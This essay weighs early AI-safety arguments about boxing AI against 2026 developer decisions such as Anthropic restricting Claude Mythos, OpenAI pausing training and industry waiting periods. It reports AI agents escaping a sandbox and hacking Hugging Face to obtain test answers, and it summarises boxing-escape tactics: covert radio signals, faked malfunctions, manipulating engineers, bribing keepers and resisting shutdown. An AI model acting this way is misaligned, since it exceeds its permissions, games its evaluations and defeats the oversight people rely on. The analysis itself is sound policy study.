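Unlike Muehlhauser and Alexander, Bengio concludes that a recipe for safe AI isn't enough without a society in which people follow it. He is fairly confident that researchers could build a useful AI that only answers questions and has no goals of its own. But anyone could then turn it into an agent by wrapping a program like AutoGPT around it.

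### Pages nobody rewrote

A newcomer can still easily come across the older answers. A copy of Alexander's FAQ on a website that mirrors LessWrong opens with an editor's note calling it several years out of date but still a solid introduction. According to another note, GPT-4 can write computer programs and outscores 89% of people on the bar exam. The notes update the reader on what AI can do, but they don't mention that companies had sold access to these systems instead of isolating them.

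AISafety.info, a website run by specialists and volunteers, answers many of the same questions. An undated copy of its *Why can’t we just “put the AI in a box”* says a powerful AI might send radio signals by manipulating its hardware, or fake a malfunction and then influence the engineers who investigate. The answer acknowledges that a box would make an AI safer but doesn't discuss whether anyone would use one. A companion answer, *Why can't we just turn the AI off*, compares the AI to a parent who would resist being killed because nobody else would protect the child. The AI Alignment Forum entry on boxing lists things an AI might offer its keeper, such as enormous wealth or cures for all diseases.

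These answers have lasted partly because they make no claims about real companies. An argument about what any goal-directed machine would do is as good or bad now as it was in 2010, whereas "They won't" describes particular organisations at a particular time, so somebody has to keep checking it.

By 2026, writers could also describe real escapes. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter for general readers, explains that OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face "to steal the answers" to a test. METR's investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so the newsletter's explanation is a simplification.

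### What weak systems show about strong ones

Leahy's evidence in 2023 was what people did with GPT-4 and the programs built on it, such as AutoGPT. AutoGPT could pursue almost any goal a user typed in, so it is a better example than AlphaGo, which Alexander had used in much the same way. But Leahy said AutoGPT wasn't dangerous yet, and people who connect a system that seems harmless to them to the internet may still isolate one that frightens them.

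Suppose a careless developer connects every model, while a selective one connects harmless models and isolates dangerous ones. Both would have connected GPT-4, so an observer who thought the two kinds of developer equally likely beforehand should still think so, even after a hundred more harmless models. The observer can tell them apart only by what happens to a model that the developer itself considers risky. If a careless developer would connect such a model nine times out of ten and a selective one three times out of ten, seeing one connected should raise the observer's estimate that the developer is careless from 50% to 75%. Seeing one isolated instead should lower it from 50% to about 13%. These figures are invented, but they show why a few decisions about risky models are better evidence than any number of decisions about harmless ones.

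People have connected weak AI systems to the internet, so Leahy and the supplement were right to reject the claim that nobody would ever connect an AI to it. But it doesn't follow that companies will treat a superintelligence like a chatbot.

There are reasons to think the habit will persist anyway. A selective developer has to recognise the dangerous model, which will probably be only somewhat more capable than the last one the company connected without disaster. By then customers will depend on the product. The temptation Muehlhauser describes also grows with ability, because a more capable model is worth more online. Fear should grow too, and much depends on which grows faster. Fear outweighed temptation, at least for a while, when Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking skills.

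The later answers also depend on a claim about how states behave, and in 2023 writers had much less conduct to observe. No government had yet had to decide whether to stop a dangerous AI of its own while a rival carried on, so writers relied on comparisons with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* disputes the assumption that whoever builds AGI first wins. Some of the dangers would remain even if a country built an AI that did what the country wanted. A small group could use the AI to seize power, and a rival might go to war beforehand to stop the country from getting it. These dangers are a good reason for governments not to race, but governments may not be persuaded.

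Yudkowsky and Soares guard against some of this uncertainty by giving both answers on boxing. If companies do become frightened and isolate a superintelligence, "They won't" will be false, but the older argument that isolation would fail will still apply. A writer who gives only "They won't" has no answer for a reader who expects companies to become more cautious.

The claim about developers' conduct matters most for systems that could do serious damage but could not escape a well-built box. For those systems, the outcome could depend on whether developers build one. They are also much closer than a superintelligence to the models companies already sell, so companies' current behavior is a better guide to how they will handle them.

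## Whether events in 2026 fit the rewritten answers

In 2023 Tegmark wrote that no player could pause alone, and Leahy told podcast listeners that people wouldn't turn AI off. Taken literally, both claims imply that a leading developer won't withhold a valuable model, or stop work on the next one, unless its rivals do the same. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily withheld its best model from the public, and OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training a new one, without waiting for an agreement. The rewritten answers are therefore wrong as unqualified statements, though how wrong depends on how much the companies gave up and whether they were worried about their customers or about the model itself.

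### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but didn't offer it to the public or announce a plan to sell it later. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old. Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model that wasn't on general sale.

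The reason was the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic wrote in the announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes its hacking ability to its programming ability, since a model that can rewrite complicated software can also find the vulnerabilities in it. This makes the hacking ability hard to separate from the programming ability that customers pay for.

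Anthropic instead offered Mythos, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a direct competitor. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use (Quartz, 2026). By June 2, roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations, for a total of about 200 (CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*).

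Anthropic restricted access because of what it saw in its own model, without waiting for a disaster. But the general restriction was short. In early June Anthropic released a public model, Claude Fable 5, according to an article on a Chinese technology site, 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company built the Fable models to offer Mythos-level abilities more widely, with safeguards that block or limit what they do in areas such as hacking and biology. Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, went only to a small group of vetted partners. For a time US export controls kept even those partners from using it, but the government imposed those controls, so they aren't evidence of Anthropic's self-restraint.

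Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the latest pair, are the same underlying model. On one test of scientific research, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards make little difference to ordinary customers there. The public therefore seems to have waited about two months for most of what Mythos could do. But eight months after the announcement, customers still need Anthropic's approval to use its full hacking ability, a restriction Anthropic could keep while selling everything else. The rewritten answers fit the two-month delay well but fit this lasting restriction badly.

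### Slowing down from behind

When OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, it also moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, TIME). *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing both the development and release of new models.

OpenAI was in a weaker position to pause than Anthropic. 爱范儿 summarises a TIME cover story in which Altman admits OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in both products and pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The same story puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $40 billion, against more than $65 billion for Anthropic. Unlike the weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, OpenAI slowed down even though it knew it was behind, so its pause is stronger evidence against the rewritten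 answers than Anthropic's decision about Mythos.

But the break-in had left OpenAI little choice, and waiting hurt its competitive position less than usual because Anthropic wasn't pulling further ahead in public. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 about a month after Fable 5, and neither company released another frontier model for nearly two months afterward.

On September 28 OpenAI delayed a model named GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want agents to be persistent, so OpenAI held the model back partly because of a trait that made it useful. AI executives were due to meet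 President Trump the next day, which may have affected when OpenAI announced the delay.

Both companies also added controls that took them less time. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar tool and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

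In its most visible statement, on November 29, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The next day, Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement. Google's statement doesn't reveal what the company holds back internally, but it suggests that at least one strong competitor saw no need to sound cautious.

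### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in September why he now wanted AI companies to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents, with no worse intentions, might be able to take over the entire internet.

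He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. That year's models couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, and studying them for such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He wrote that researchers can learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about laboratory research but a weaker answer to the 2023 pause letter, whose signers also wanted governments involved, because governments need time whether or not researchers can learn much from the models.

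Amodei proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others, and it doesn't require a company to slow down.

In a second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced steps that fit the rewritten answers. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve their alignment and make their weights harder to steal. The existing models stayed on sale, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company was also moving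 more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

News reports often confused this with a separate decision. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. The pause delayed some launches. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research into making future models more capable.

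Amodei wants Congress to require more than Anthropic does alone. He proposes that:

- companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
- government agencies, or outside bodies they license, test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk;
- evaluators with employee-like access work inside every frontier company;
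- companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones;
- the government slows the frontier itself, preferably by blocking models that pass certain thresholds until safety and security have improved to match.

Such a law would cover the developer's own work inside the company, which most of the precautions described in early explainers never did. It would also take time to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

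### Holding back from customers and from the machine

Anthropic withheld Mythos because people might misuse it. A filter that keeps a model from helping criminals does nothing to stop it from acting on goals of its own, which was the early explainers' main fear. One model can pose both dangers, and Mythos 5 had also gone beyond its task in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

| Step | Main danger | What the company held back |
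|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos, April | Misuse | Public access |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer | Loss of control | Work on stronger models |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Loss of control | Public release |
| Anthropic pauses new releases, autumn | Misuse | Public release |
| Anthropic limits staff use of one model | Misbehaviour that monitoring might miss | Use inside the company |
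| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Theft of weights and poor alignment | Work on a stronger model |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Runaway self-improvement | Use in capabilities research |

A developer may use a model heavily even when the public can't use it. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from these figures that AI alone was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If METR's estimate is even roughly right, the most important user of a new model is the company that made it.

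An unreleased model that helps design its successor affects what happens next, even though it has no customers. The rewritten answers concentrate on products, so a reader could easily miss this and conclude that a model without customers isn't doing much. That was true of Alexander's superintelligence in a cave, which was useless until somebody took its advice.

Anthropic has been much stricter with customers than with its own researchers. It has limited outside access to Mythos's hacking skill for eight months, but it promises to keep a new model out of capabilities research for only two weeks. An obvious commercial explanation is that a company can sell a filtered model in place of an unfiltered one but has no substitute for research time.

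### What a few weeks are worth

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure he is right, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap.

The AI Futures Project, which models how AI might speed up its own development, estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by far less, a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

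A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, while Lifland estimated two earlier milestones:

| Wait before each new model joins research | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
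|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

A wait delays progress by less than its full length because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose research goes 1.5 times as fast with each new model as with the last. During a 14-day wait, researchers do two-thirds of the work they could have done with the new model, so they fall behind by a third of 14 days, or a little under five. Over six generations, that adds up to 28 days. A 60-day wait sets them back 20 days per generation, or 120 days over six. The speedup and number of generations are invented, but the resulting totals are not far from the forecasts.

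All the estimates in the table come from one model, so Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's. The estimates also assume that a developer keeps up the waits until the milestones arrive, which Anthropic has not promised to do. Even so, 126 days is only a sixth to a third of Amodei's own aim. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. He had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop, and after reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85.

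But the arrival date of dangerous AI is the wrong measure for part of what Anthropic did. A delay meant to protect the next model's weights succeeds if thieves can't take them, even if it postpones superintelligence by only three days. Moving a hundred people to safety for six weeks adds more than eleven person-years of safety work and takes that effort away from capabilities. This probably matters at least as much as moving the start date.

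The larger disagreement is about how much time researchers need. Amodei thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, no company could wait long enough by itself, even if its executives were sincere.

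### Fear, rivals and self-interest

The order of events fits the sceptics' expectation that developers become careful when danger becomes visible. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. OpenAI paused training after the July break-in, and Amodei cited the same break-in as a reason to slow the whole industry. With Mythos, evidence of the model's abilities was enough to prompt caution. Events only partly match Pinker's view, since he expected testing to come before any harm, and Hugging Face was harmed. Russell's 2020 forecast of early warnings followed by restrictions was closer. None of these cases tests what developers would do about a danger they can't see, such as a machine that behaves well because it expects them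 to be watching.

The size of the steps suggests that competition limits developers' caution. Amodei wants a law that makes everybody wait 60 to 90 days, but his own company will wait 14. That gap is about as close as a company comes to publishing how much more caution it would accept if its competitors had to accept it too. It doesn't reflect competitive pressure alone, because Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment and said it might grow. In October Altman took OpenAI's employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

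Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that the company was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race benefits the leader, and the proposal also fits the 2013 race model, in which a team with a long lead can take precautions and still win. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample, because OpenAI had admitted it was behind and no accident with that model had forced the delay.

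Other critics think the companies were protecting their reputations. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that he didn't think Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine. By November the company had more reason to appear careful. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the delay, and the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

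One morning's share price is poor evidence of motive. Investors may have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. If they did reward the delay, that also fits poorly with the rewritten answers. Leahy had argued in 2023 that share prices depended on putting AI into wide use, but this company's share price rose after it announced that it would build its next model later.

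The proposed law also only partly fits the cynical reading. Rules that bind every developer would help a company that already follows some of them, and large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting the federal rules to be mostly a floor, so that states could go further, and as opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection would ask for federal rules that states could not exceed and for weaker liability.

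Amodei's motives are unusually hard to judge because his strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is meant to make caution profitable. He asks people who choose Anthropic over a competitor because of a responsible practice to tell the competitor, and he says the competitor then becomes much more interested in the practice. On this theory, sincere and cynical companies would both announce popular precautions and profit from them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes forces its choice. He also objects that a company can improve others' practices this way only by racing towards superintelligence itself, which encourages them to race too.

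A precaution would be more revealing if it no longer helped the developer's business. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety work isn't good enough in January. If a competitor releases a clearly stronger model before then, and Anthropic's customers start to leave, another delay would be hard to explain as marketing.
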